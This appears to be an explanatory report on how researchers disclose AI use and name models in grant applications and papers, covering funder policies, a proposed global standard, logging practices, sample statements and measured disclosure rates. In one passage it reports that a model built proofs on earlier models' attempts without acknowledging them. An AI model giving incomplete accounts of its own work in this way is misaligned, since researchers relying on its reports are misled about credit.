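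NASA required much more detail. Its *Archived 2024 FAQ* told applicants to cite, in the references, any material that was not the team's own product. For a professional writer, they had to give the writer's name and contributions. For AI, they had to give the program's name, its version number, the date and time, and a statement of how they used it. Giving a time makes sense for a single exchange with a chatbot, but it is unclear what time someone should have given after revising a section with a model over three weeks.

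CREW, a small Scottish funder of water research, unusually asks applicants who intend to use AI in the project itself to name the tools and the provider. Its examples are ChatGPT and Copilot, so a product name is enough. Asking for a model snapshot at that stage would achieve little, since the provider might retire the model before the work began. Applicants could instead name the model they expect to use and promise to record the one they do use.

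For most applications, funders can reasonably choose not to ask for the model's name. Nobody will try to replicate an application, and reviewers can judge the plan whichever model edited the text. The exception is a plan that depends on a model, for example to label 50,000 documents over three years. Reviewers then need to know whether the model is good enough for the task and whether the researchers will still have access to it in the third year. A careful applicant would explain this in the methods, whatever the funder's AI policy requires.

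### Reports and papers

NASA applied its citation rule to both proposals and award reports. CREW wants projects to acknowledge AI tools in everything they produce, including reports and publications. NIH's reminders cover manuscripts and presentations but don't mention progress reports. The NSF, UKRI and Wellcome policies cover applications and their review, so they include no instructions for naming a model in a finished paper.

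NIH asks authors to describe in their papers how they used AI in the research and data analysis, including methods "for reproducibility". If a model produced the data, the description should arguably include the model's exact version and settings, though NIH doesn't say so explicitly.

Concealing the use of AI can be research misconduct. NIH's examples include altering images with AI without full disclosure, which may be falsification, and claiming that AI-generated data were obtained some other way. None of the examples concerns an imprecise model name. The federal Office of Research Integrity issued guidance on generative AI in August 2026. According to the University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, the guidance creates no new rules and explains how the existing definitions of misconduct apply.

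| Funder | Applications | Reports | Papers | Name or version? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH, 2025 and 2026 | Describe the use; no substantially AI-developed sections | Not mentioned | Describe the use and methods for reproducibility | Neither |
| NSF, 2023 | Disclosure encouraged | No request | No request | Neither |
| UKRI, July 2026 | Transparency expected | Outside the policy | Outside the policy | Neither |
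| Wellcome, July 2026 | Substantive use must be declared | Outside the policy | Outside the policy | Neither |
| NASA, 2024 | Cite AI material | Cite AI material | Outside the rule | Program name, version, date and time |
| CREW, undated | Describe planned use | Acknowledge AI tools | Acknowledge AI tools | Tool and provider |

### The plan for a Vancouver Standard

A researcher with one grant and three target journals may face four different sets of instructions. In early 2025 Bert Seghers, the president of the European Network of Research Integrity Offices, proposed a global standard to Kari Weaver, who manages AI projects for a group of university libraries in Ontario. They took the idea to the World Conference on Research Integrity, which has produced several international codes of conduct. The 2026 conference in Vancouver made it a main theme.

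In the project described in *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026), a core team drafts proposals and processes the replies to three public consultations. COPE, the International Science Council, the publishers' association STM and the Global Young Academy support the project. The team includes Lorelei Lingard, who led the interviews with 18 journal editors, and several people who had already designed their own disclosure formats. The standard will apply only to peer-reviewed articles for now, so it won't settle what to write in a grant application.

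The first consultation, from December 2025 to February 2026, asked what a good standard would look like. Participants first read the International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025), in which Weaver and Seghers compared four existing approaches:

- a badge that shows roughly how much AI contributed
- a free-form statement of the kind most journals accept
- an IBM toolkit that builds a short statement from an author's answers
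- a fixed list of tasks with room for description

They argued that badges hold too little information, that free-form statements are hard to compare, and that the IBM toolkit handles only one AI tool per statement. They viewed the task list most favorably but warned that using it consistently takes effort.

Respondents broadly supported a structured format of that last kind and wanted the burden to be proportionate to the use. They disagreed about whether disclosure is mainly for accountability, reproducibility or ethical transparency. The support for structure is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because respondents had just read a comparison that favoured it, and one of its two examples was Weaver's own framework. The disagreement about purpose matters more for naming models, because reproducing a measurement requires the model's version, whereas holding an author accountable may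 require only the author's name.

### What the draft leaves out

For the second consultation, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) proposed that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Authors would ask whether a peer in their discipline would reasonably need to know about the use to understand how they did the research or to judge its reliability. They would have to disclose a substantive use even if they checked the model's answer afterwards, and many small uses can add up to a substantive one. Grammar correction and polishing are generally exempt.

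Authors would then classify each use under one of 18 research tasks, from "idea generation" to "editing or rewriting". The draft contains detailed questions about the threshold, the list of tasks, and where the information should go, but none about whether to name the tool, model or version.

This omission is strange because two of the purposes in the team's own first document depend on the name. The team wanted readers to be able to work out which papers are affected if someone discovers a problem with a particular model, and it wanted researchers to learn from colleagues which tools are useful in their field. A statement that says only that AI helped with "qualitative data analysis" serves neither purpose.

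The team had considered naming the tool and version. Weaver, Perkins and Seghers (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, slides from the second of two sessions in Vancouver, suggest a statement with three parts. Authors would first give the "task, tool, version, stage, role", then explain what people checked, and finally state what nobody could check, such as the unrecorded actions of an AI agent. The last part would be especially useful when one agent hands work to others and the authors never learn which models did it. Perhaps the team means to add the tool and version when it turns the list of tasks into a reporting format. If it doesn't, journals will go on making their own rules about naming models.

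The sample disclosures discussed at the first session show why it would help to settle this. In the slides for *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, Seghers, Weaver and Perkins (2026) invited about a hundred participants to stand nearer to or further from a sign depending on how much they agreed that a published statement was sufficient. One statement gave the dates of two sessions, described the prompts and offered the full chat logs, but called the model "ChatGPT 5o", which looks like a mixture of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another named no tool, although it reported that "generative AI" had contributed to the findings by helping to identify themes in project reports, and had put some themes in the wrong place.

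### What people still disagree about

Researchers still disagree about which uses of AI to disclose and in how much detail. One proposition at a conference in Vancouver was that researchers should disclose AI-assisted idea generation even if they use none of the ideas. Dozens of people walked to "strongly disagree" and a few stood at "strongly agree", according to conference reporting quoted in a reader comment under Jones (2026), *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*. The same comment quotes Adya Misra as wanting to know only that authors used AI and take responsibility, and calling the rest "a waste of time". That much disclosure would be enough for a paragraph polished with AI, but not for the misplaced themes.

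People also disagree about where in a paper to disclose AI use. Authors could describe AI alongside their other methods, where readers see what it did, or in a separate statement, which is easier for readers to find and for software to compare. Weaver and colleagues point out that a separate statement treats AI as uniquely suspicious and may look obsolete once everyone uses AI. Naming the model in the methods and again in a short structured statement would serve both readers and people who study the use of models, and would add a line or two to the paper.

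Many respondents to the first consultation wanted every paper to include a statement, even if the authors had nothing to disclose. At present, authors who include no statement may never have considered whether their AI use was substantive. In the draft's sample statement, the authors declare that they "did not use any AI that meets the threshold for disclosure". Requiring this would make authors consider the question, but readers still couldn't tell an author who used no AI from one who used it to polish every page.

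The hardest question may be how much authors should report about their checks. The draft's examples range from a bare assurance that the authors reviewed everything to an account of who reran which analysis against the raw data. Participants in Vancouver ranked verifying AI outputs as their greatest concern, but some people consider detailed records an excessive burden. The slides from the second session distinguish between taking responsibility, inspecting the output, auditing the process and replicating the result. Of these, only replication clearly requires the exact model, and only if it means running the model again.

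The standard is behind schedule. In May, the team planned to publish it in December 2026. The second consultation then ran from July to 16 October, and the team now expects to refine a draft between late 2026 and early 2027. According to STM's *AI disclosure in research* (2026), publishers will be able to comment on that draft in a third consultation.

### One standard or many

The practical case for one standard is that authors would know what to record before they chose a journal, editors could compare statements from different fields, and software could collect them. Young, who trains researchers to use AI, says questions about how to document it became much more common in the six months before June.

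The International Science Council document also predicts that a standard will remove the stigma of using AI, because everyone will disclose it in the same way. This is plausible in the long run, but in Schilke and Reimann's experiments disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory. A common form may make a disclosure look routine without changing a sceptical referee's opinion of what it discloses.

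The case for letting fields differ is that the same use of AI can matter in one and not in another. In Vancouver, Seghers and colleagues asked whether a chemical engineer should disclose using AI to polish text, and then whether a philosopher should. A slightly altered phrase rarely changes a measured yield, but it can change a philosophical argument. Young makes a similar point about computational biology and qualitative social research. The draft allows for this by referring to a peer in the author's own discipline, so chemists and philosophers could apply the same threshold and reach different answers.

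The list of tasks is less adaptable. Nine of the 18 entries concern study design or data handling, and none mentions proofs. A mathematician who got the key lemma from GPT-6 Astra would have to list that help as "idea generation" or "hypothesis development", neither of which describes a complete argument. The team would let fields add sub-categories, and mathematics needs one.

Fields can still identify models in the same way, since GPT-6 Astra is the same model in a philosophy paper as in a chemistry paper. A standard could therefore let each discipline decide when authors must disclose a model, but fix the form of the entry: model name, snapshot if known, provider, and dates of use. The team wants the standard to be no harder to follow in places with little institutional support, so it would need to accept "not shown" as an answer. A researcher who relies on a free chat product may have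 no way to find out which snapshot they used.

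## Writing a statement that names the model usefully

Until a shared standard exists, authors have to work out the wording for themselves. The work has five steps: keeping a log during the project, sorting the uses of AI by what the model did, choosing what details to report for each use, deciding where to put the statement, and having every co-author confirm it. The log matters most because the other steps depend on it.

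### Keeping a log

One line per use is enough if it gives the date, the person, the product, the model and setting shown on the screen, the task, and what happened to the output:

> 14 October, Ana: ChatGPT, GPT-6 on Pro. Shortened section 2. Kept about half of the changes.

Ana doesn't need to know that the Pro setting runs GPT-6 Astra, since her co-authors can look that up later from the label and the date. Researchers who use a model through a script can have the script save the model's identifier with every answer.

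Saved conversations are even better. *Beyond Citation* (2025), from the Modern Language Association's Style Center, advises authors to show where the AI's part ends and their own begins, which a citation alone can't do. It gives the example of Anna Mills, an educator who reports her prompts in notes and links to her chat transcripts or appends them.

Some transcripts are too sensitive to publish. Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, deals with this by separating disclosure from documentation, which authors often merge. A disclosure is a brief statement that names the tool and its general purpose. Documentation is a structured record of what the authors put into the model, what they kept or rejected, and how they checked it. Authors can keep this record private, summarize it or redact it if it would expose patients, participants or unpublished manuscripts. For example, a psychotherapy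 researcher could describe the kind of prompt used on an interview without publishing the interview.

Cwik's distinction is helpful because it lets authors keep more detail on file than they publish. The templates that come with it are harder to judge, because Cwik developed them alone and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether researchers find them practical. The eight sets of materials also seem like a lot for someone who used a model to label one spreadsheet.

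The log should also cover the files that go with the model. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) describe Angermeir's attempt to reproduce published studies in more detail. Of the 85 papers examined, 18 used OpenAI's models and shared materials such as code. Only five of those were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. The other 13 could not be run, so the version of the model made no difference.

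### Choosing the detail for each use

Authors should group their uses of AI by what the model did, because one product can do several jobs in the same paper. Baltes and colleagues want a separate declaration for each job. Their example is a paper on DevBench, a test of coding models, in which GPT-4o wrote the test problems, nine models attempted them and o3-mini scored the answers. A single list of all the models would have hidden which one wrote the problems and which one scored the answers.

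The table suggests how much to report for three common kinds of use. AI-written analysis code falls between the last two columns. If the authors publish the code, readers can check it much as they would check a proof. Otherwise, the statement needs nearly as much detail as it would for data.

| Field | Language help | Proof or idea that readers can check | Data, labels or scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
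| Model name | Helpful, but the product may do | Yes | Yes |
| Snapshot | No | If the paper makes claims about the model | Yes |
| Access route | Product | Product or agent software | Product or service, and host |
| Dates | Month | Months | Exact dates |
| Settings | No | Reasoning effort, if known | All that affect the output |
| Prompts or transcripts | No | For the key steps, if possible | All prompts, and the outputs |
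| Part of the paper affected | Sections | Lemmas or theorems | Results that use the output |
| Human checking | One sentence | Who checked the argument, and how | Agreement with human judgement |
| Number of attempts | No | If the paper makes claims about the model | Repeated runs and prompts tried |
| Funding or privileged access | No | Yes | Yes |

It is easy to forget to name the tool through which a model was used. Baltes and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, use the same underlying models but give quite different answers, because Copilot automatically adds material from the user's project. An author who used Copilot should therefore name both Copilot and the model.

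The number of attempts can change how a reader interprets a success. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave 200 randomly chosen open conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced candidate proofs or counterexamples for 82. They gave the remaining 118 to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which produced 26 more, and the last 92 to GPT-6 Astra Pro, which produced 17. Someone who published one of those 17 and wrote only "GPT-6 Astra Pro found the proof" would leave out that two other models had failed on the same conjecture, and that all three had failed on 75 others.

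Attempts matter for data too, because a researcher can try many prompts and report only the one that gave an interesting result. Baltes and colleagues cite research in which changing only a prompt's formatting shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore ask for the full text of the final prompt, the number of repeated runs, and a summary of the other prompts tried. They concede that reporting these details won't stop anyone from picking a convenient prompt, but it gives people who repeat the study something to test.

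### What the detailed guidelines require

The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues are the most thorough of the three. Twenty-two researchers wrote them for studies in software engineering and last revised them in June 2026. They apply only when a model takes part in the research, so they don't cover proofreading or translation. They also distinguish what authors must do from what they should do, which makes them easier to follow than a long list of equally important items.

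In the paper, authors must give the exact name and version of the model or tool, the date of the study, and every setting they chose that affects the output. They should also report settings they left at their defaults, since the company can change these later, and explain why they chose that model. They must publish all their prompts in a supplement, with examples in the paper. Complete conversation logs are usually recommended, but they are required in studies of how people use commercial products, unless the logs would identify participants or reveal confidential information.

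One of their sample statements gives the model as `gpt-4`, version 0125-Preview, on Microsoft's Azure service, with four settings, the date and a "system fingerprint". The fingerprint is a code for the configuration that produced an answer. Researchers can use it to detect a change in the configuration, but not to restore the old one. For an open-weight model on the authors' own computer, the equivalent is a checksum, a short code calculated from the model file. A reader with suitable hardware can download the same file and confirm that it matches.

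Another sample, for a study of interview transcripts, names Claude Opus 4.7, the route, the task and the location of the logs. It omits the date, which Baltes and colleagues require a few pages later. The sample only illustrates how to declare that a model was used, but an author in a hurry might copy it without adding anything.

They are fairly relaxed about enforcement. A referee who can't find the version in the paper or its appendices should normally ask for a minor revision. If a detail of a commercial product isn't public, authors should report what they can see and describe the rest as a limitation. The requirements are stricter for instruments than for objects of study. A researcher may evaluate a product whose details are undisclosed, because the findings are useful, but must fully disclose the tools used to measure it. A closed model that scores other models therefore needs more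 explanation than the models it scores.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's list, written for political and social scientists, adds items that matter when researchers have modified a model, such as the training data, the learning rate and the hardware. Someone who sent texts to an unmodified model can skip many of these. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also recommend releasing the codebook, the instructions given to human coders, alongside the prompt, because researchers seldom copy one into the other word for word. Readers can then see whether the coders and the model were given the same task.

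Their worked examples are less precise than the list. The entry for the open-weight model Mistral-7B identifies the version only as "accessed on date of analysis". It does not specify whether this was the base model or the one trained to follow instructions, or whether it ran locally or on someone else's service. An author should use the entry as a template and add the missing details, because copying it as written would not tell readers which model produced the labels.

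Cwik's fields are less technical and focus more on what people did. For substantive uses, authors would describe the material they entered, any corrections they made, and whether the AI influenced the argument or conclusions. Cwik includes translation among these uses, but Baltes and colleagues leave it out altogether. Cwik's choice seems better for a paper translated in full.

### Five real statements

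The AI statement by Jenne and colleagues names no model. It says that "generative AI tools" gave feedback on the methodology and on the clarity of the paper, helped to write the prompts for the study, created figures and tables, and wrote code. Elsewhere, the paper names the three models that attempted the conjectures, gives the reasoning effort and prints the main prompts, so readers learn far more about the models under study than about the ones that helped with the work.

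That hardly matters for the figures and the feedback on clarity. It may matter more for the prompts, because they are part of the experiment and a prompt drafted by a GPT model might happen to suit GPT models, though readers can examine the wording themselves. It is also easy to write a model's name inconsistently. In this paper, the caption of a chart of computing use calls the second model GPT-5.6 Sol, while the text calls it GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

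*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), a paper about AI disclosures, names only products when it describes the AI help its authors received with writing and data work. They used ChatGPT for language editing and organization, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to help collect, process and analyse the data. The methods section does name a model, GPT-5.6 Terra at low reasoning effort, which read every paper in the collection and extracted its disclosures. A reader can therefore identify the model that produced the labels but not the one that helped to write the code. The paper also doesn't report how often the labels were wrong, which is a more serious gap, because Jin and colleagues were still checking a sample by hand when they posted it.

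Their own results illustrate the problem with product names. They list the 50 oldest open problems that papers reported solving with substantial help from AI. The list gives no model for two of these problems, only "ChatGPT" for three, and only the name of an agent system, such as TARS, for four. Someone who wanted to know which models can solve problems from before 1990 would have to leave those nine out.

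Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The Sum-Product Conjecture Holds for Fixed-Field Lattice Product Constructions*, give six complete model names: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. They also list what the models did, from literature searches to "proposing key arguments", but they don't connect the two lists. A reader can't tell which arguments came from a model, or which of the six models supplied them. If Lemley and Chew had kept a log, they could have added a sentence naming the theorem and the model.

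Burton and Juschenko (2026) state in *Entropic rates from eigenfunction structure for ×2×3* what they used AI models for, but not which model they used for each task. They used Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, mainly to rule out their own incorrect ideas, then to keep track of constants and parameters, and lastly to find typos. They wrote the paper line by line themselves and had Claude check each line.

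This is very useful to a sceptical reader. One of their theorems contains the constant 2<sup>43</sup>, and a reader who knows that a model helped to manage such numbers can check them first. It matters little which of the four Claude models helped. The statement is less clear about where the correct ideas came from. Burton and Juschenko mention AI only as a way to exclude wrong ideas, so a reader will probably assume that the correct ones were their own, but they don't quite say that.

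The longest account is by Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. Between July and September 2026, they used Codex with Sol, and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) with Opus and Fable. These names refer to model families and include no version numbers, so readers have to use the dates to narrow down the versions. The team estimates that it used about 40 weekly allowances of a Codex subscription plan and 20 of a Claude plan. They say they have no complete token count, and that one would not capture the mix of computing resources anyway.

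Three months contain 13 weeks, so by this rough estimate the project consumed as much as three Codex subscriptions and one and a half Claude subscriptions in constant use. A mathematician with a single subscription can see from this that a month of work is unlikely to produce the same result. Nobody can convert the figure into a precise cost or amount of computing, especially if the companies later change what a weekly allowance includes.

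Zimmermann and colleagues also report what went wrong, which the other four statements mostly leave out. They first had models check each other's informal proofs, but errors got through, so they began using Lean. Later they had Codex and Claude Code turn the Lean proofs into ordinary mathematical prose, found the drafts too hard to read, and wrote the proof ideas largely by hand. Knowing this could save another group weeks, and they could not learn it from a list of models.

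### Agents and mixed workflows

An agent works through many steps by itself, and may search the web, run programs or hand work to other agents, so crediting everything to one model can mislead. If an agent found a proof by retrieving a little-known paper, for example, the search tool deserves much of the credit. Baltes and colleagues ask authors to report separately what the model reasoned and wrote, which tools it called, and how it interacted with people or other agents.

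They also distinguish the instructions that researchers gave an agent from those it used in a particular run. Only a record of the run can show the difference. These records get long, as when one research group published 120 runs of three programming agents, which contained 2,822 exchanges with a model. Records of that length belong in an archive, with a short summary in the paper.

The simplest summary describes the work stage by stage. Zimmermann and colleagues describe six stages, from early exploration to the final Lean proofs, for which they used Codex with "Astra Ultra". They also publish the last version of their instructions to the agents, and warn that earlier runs used different instructions and that the files are not a complete record of prompts or rejected attempts. Readers are much less likely to overestimate how complete a record is if they are told what is missing.

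Work handed from one model to the next needs an extra clause. When GPT-6 Astra Pro produced 11 proofs in the study by Jenne and colleagues, seven of them built on the earlier models' attempts, and GPT-6 Astra Pro did not acknowledge this. An author who copied such a proof and credited only the last model would repeat the omission. A better sentence would be:

> GPT-6 Astra Pro completed the proof of Lemma 4, starting from partial results by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

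If the software doesn't show which models it used, authors can write "Codex may have passed some of the work to other models, which it did not identify". Otherwise, readers may assume that one model did everything.

### When nobody recorded the version

Authors who kept no log can often work out part of what they used. Chat histories carry dates, invoices show which subscription they had, and a provider's release notes show which models were available at the time. Asking the chatbot for its version is unreliable, because a model can give the wrong name.

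If authors can't find out the version, they should say so and report what they do know. Cwik used Elicit, an AI tool for literature searches, on 24 April 2026 and found that it displayed no version. The supplement to the article gives the subscription plan, the date and the search steps, and includes the report that Elicit exported. That is probably the best anyone could do. Cwik also reports using ChatGPT Pro on 30 April for the language of the article, but this names only the product, plan and date, not the model.

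For language help, one honest sentence settles the matter:

> We used ChatGPT in spring 2026 and did not record which model answered.

Authors who don't know which version they used should not fill in the newest model available at the time. A wrong name is worse than none, because readers know to be careful when the version is missing but have no reason to doubt a false one.

A missing version is more serious when the model produced data, such as text labels. The authors could use a model they can identify to relabel a random sample, and report how often the new labels match the old ones. Close agreement would suggest that the result doesn't depend much on which version was used. If the labels differ a lot, the authors should probably redo the whole task, which is less work than it sounds now that models label text quickly.

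### Placing the statement and agreeing on it

Venues have different rules on where to disclose AI use, and those rules come first. Where authors have a choice, research uses belong in the methods section. Baltes and colleagues note that authors often remove the acknowledgements for anonymous review, so a disclosure there would be missing when referees need it. Authors can disclose language help at the end of the paper.

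If a paper has no methods section, the statement has to go somewhere else. Burton and Juschenko put theirs directly after the main theorems and before the first chapter, where nearly every reader will see it. Zimmermann and colleagues put a paragraph in the introduction and the full account in an appendix. This suits a long account, because a reader who skips the appendix still learns that AI played a substantial part.

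Finally, every co-author should confirm the statement, because the person who writes it may not know what the others did. It is better to ask each person "What did you use AI for that isn't listed here?" than "Is this all right?", which invites a quick yes. As a condition of authorship, Baltes and colleagues required each of the 22 authors to read the complete guidelines and stand behind all of them, including the parts that others had written. Confirming an AI statement is a smaller request because the statement is much shorter.

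### A weak statement rewritten

Suppose three researchers study why town councils cut down street trees. They submit their paper with this statement:

> We used AI tools, including ChatGPT, to support this research. We reviewed all outputs and take full responsibility for the content.

A reader can't tell from this what the AI did. When the three compare how they used AI, they find that one had ChatGPT improve the English, another had an open-weight model label 2,400 council decisions, and the third had Codex write the analysis script.

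The language help needs only a short form, at the end of the paper:

> One author used ChatGPT in October 2026 to improve the English of the introduction and discussion, but did not record which model it used. All three authors checked the edited text.

The research uses need a full form, in the methods section:

> We used Gemma 4 31B (revision 7c1e0ab, 16-bit precision) to label 2,400 council decisions by whether they gave public safety as a reason. We ran it on our computer from 3 to 6 September 2026 at temperature 0. We tried four prompts on 100 other decisions and kept the one whose labels best matched ours. We then ran the task three times and used the majority label. The runs disagreed on 11 decisions. Two of us labelled 300 randomly chosen decisions without seeing the model's answers, and its labels matched ours on 273 of them (91%). Codex, running GPT-6 Astra (`gpt-6-astra`) at high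 reasoning effort, wrote the script for the statistical analysis on 10 and 11 September. Codex did not show whether it passed any work to other models. One of us read the whole script and recalculated the main result separately. OpenAI gave us free credits for this work and had no other part in the study. Our archive contains the prompts, all the labels, the script and the record of the Codex session.

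The most important number in the full form is the 91% agreement between the model and the researchers. The original statement had only "we reviewed all outputs" in its place. At that rate, the model disagreed with the researchers on about one decision in eleven. If the study's main finding is that councils mention safety two percentage points more often than they did ten years ago, those disagreements could account for the whole increase.

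The revision code, the precision and the prompt trials can move to a supplement if the journal limits the length of the methods section. The model names, the dates and the rate of agreement should stay in the paper.

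## How often authors disclose, and what editors can do when they do not

Few authors write anything as detailed as the street-tree statement, and most published papers contain no AI statement. Studies have found statements in as few as one paper in a thousand and as many as nearly two in three. Much of the difference comes from where the researchers looked and how each venue asked its authors to disclose.

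### From one paper in a thousand to two in three

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) gives the lowest count. It collected the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025 and found that about 70% had one. Of those with a policy, 3,556 allowed AI and required disclosure, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing, and found them in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025.

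The main weakness of this count is its sample. He and Bu downloaded the papers through links in OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Many downloads failed, and papers from open-access publishers were easier to get.

Cokyasar (2026) largely avoided this problem in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* by sampling 12,866 articles from 250 engineering journals, including subscription articles, and weighting them to represent about 1.8 million. Software searched for disclosures of AI help with the text, and Cokyasar read every stored document it flagged. No article from before 2023 had such a statement. The share with one was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025, the latter almost nine times He and Bu's figure for early 2025.

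Most of these statements came from Elsevier. In 2025, 7.0% of the sampled Elsevier articles had one, compared with 2.2% at MDPI, 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley, and none at the American Chemical Society. Elsevier asks authors to put the declaration in a section of its own, and Cokyasar concludes that the share "largely records where authors are asked to declare". This explanation is convincing, because Elsevier's authors don't seem to use AI more than other authors. A study by He and Bu estimated more AI text at the open-access publishers MDPI and Frontiers than at Elsevier, although its download links would have missed many of Elsevier's subscription articles.

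The newest figures come from a single Elsevier journal, *Ophthalmology Science*. Inooka, Yuki and Nishiguchi (2026), in *Lexical Diffusion*, found that 28 of its 633 research articles disclosed AI help with writing. The share rose from 2.3% in 2024 to 3.2% in 2025 and 7.6% in the first issues of 2026. The last figure is based on only 16 articles with disclosures, but it suggests that counts from 2024 are already out of date.

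The measured rate also depends on what counts as disclosure. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports a rate of 2.5% among 2,046 articles from the first half of 2025. But Cokyasar would not have counted the 12 of its 51 statements that concerned software for transcribing interviews, or the few that said the authors had used no AI.

Medical journals can also count the disclosures authors make on submission forms, which readers may never see. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of them. The rate rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October, according to the news summary *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

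The JAMA Network's journals had a lower disclosure rate. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found disclosures in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted between September 2023 and May 2025. Their later letter in *JAMA* covers more than 105,000 manuscripts. According to the same news summary, the rate in that letter was 3.3% overall and rose from 1.71% in August 2023 to 5.97% in October 2025.

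These low rates are surprising because both publishers required authors to answer the question. An author who leaves AI out of the acknowledgements may have forgotten or never seen the rule, but the other 94% of manuscripts at the BMJ journals came from authors who were asked directly and disclosed no AI use.

Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found statements in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to write a separate section on AI, while EMNLP let them answer in a checklist. Computer scientists presumably also use the tools more and feel less embarrassed about them. In De Bie's count of mathematics preprints, 44% had a statement of some kind.

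| Count | What it covers | Share with a disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and Bu | Published papers in many fields, early 2025; writing help | 0.43% |
| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | Published papers, first half of 2025; any use, or a statement of no use | 2.5% |
| Cokyasar | Published engineering papers, 2025; writing help | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | Submissions to BMJ journals, 2024; any use | 5.7% |
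| *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* | Submissions to JAMA Network journals, October 2025; any use | 6.0% |
| Inooka and colleagues | Published papers in one eye journal, early 2026; writing help | 7.6% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Accepted EMNLP papers, 2025; any use | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Submissions to ICLR 2026; any use | 64% |

### Whether the rules change what authors do

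He and Bu's title says that journal policies have failed to curb AI-assisted writing. To test this, they estimated how much AI text the abstracts of 5.2 million papers contained, using a method from *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). People and models favour different words, so He and Bu counted the adjectives in a large group of abstracts and calculated which mixture of human and AI text would best explain the counts. This gives an estimate for the group but can't show whether any particular paper contains AI text.

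The estimated share of AI text grew in journals with and without a policy, and the monthly growth rates did not differ significantly. Three other ways of estimating the share gave similar trends.

This result counts less against the policies than it may seem to. Of the journals that allow AI, 96.8% allow it for writing and editing, so most of the policies were not meant to reduce its use. He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the study.

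It is fairer to judge policies by whether they make authors disclose more. He and Bu suggest that they may, because disclosure is rising and two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy. But about 70% of the journals had a policy, so we would expect roughly that share even if policies made no difference. The comparison can't settle the question, because it covers only 76 papers and the journals vary greatly in size.

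The differences between publishers are better evidence. Elsevier and Wiley both have AI policies, but authors disclose AI use five times as often at Elsevier as at Wiley. Elsevier gives them a heading and a standard sentence to complete. A journal that wants more disclosures should probably start by changing its manuscript template.

*Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, the preprint of the BMJ study, concludes that compulsory questions "may have only limited value" and that journals also need other measures. At the JAMA Network, disclosures more than tripled in the two years after the question became compulsory, so disclosure must also depend on how common and how respectable AI use has become.

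Peer review provides a little evidence about the effect of bans. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) prohibited its referees from using generative AI in late 2023. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports that an AI-text detector's detections in referees' comments fell that quarter and then resumed their rise. The paper describes the fall as more than 50%, but the counts it gives fell from 46 to 34, or about 26%. Either way, the ban seems to have had only a brief effect.

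### How large the gap is

He and Bu calculate that in the first quarter of 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Since 0.43% of papers disclosed, their estimate of use must have been about 17% (0.43% × 40). If authors in fact disclosed at the rate that Cokyasar found in engineering, the gap would be much smaller:

17% ÷ 3.7% ≈ 4.6

The ratio of estimated use to disclosure therefore falls from 40:1 to about 5:1 when the same estimate of use is compared with a different count of disclosures. The second ratio is rough because it combines an estimate of use across many fields with a count of disclosures in one field.

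The estimate of use is also uncertain, because the method estimates the share of text written by AI, not the share of papers that used it. If half of all abstracts were one-third AI text, the result would be about the same as if one abstract in six were written entirely by AI. More than 17% of authors would then have used AI, and the gap between use and disclosure would be wider.

The AACR's figures avoid some of these problems because both come from the same journals. The detector flagged 2,749 of the 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024, or 23%. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required them to. If this refers to flagged manuscripts, fewer than 690 included a disclosure and more than 2,000 did not, so flagged manuscripts outnumbered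 disclosures by at least 4 to 1.

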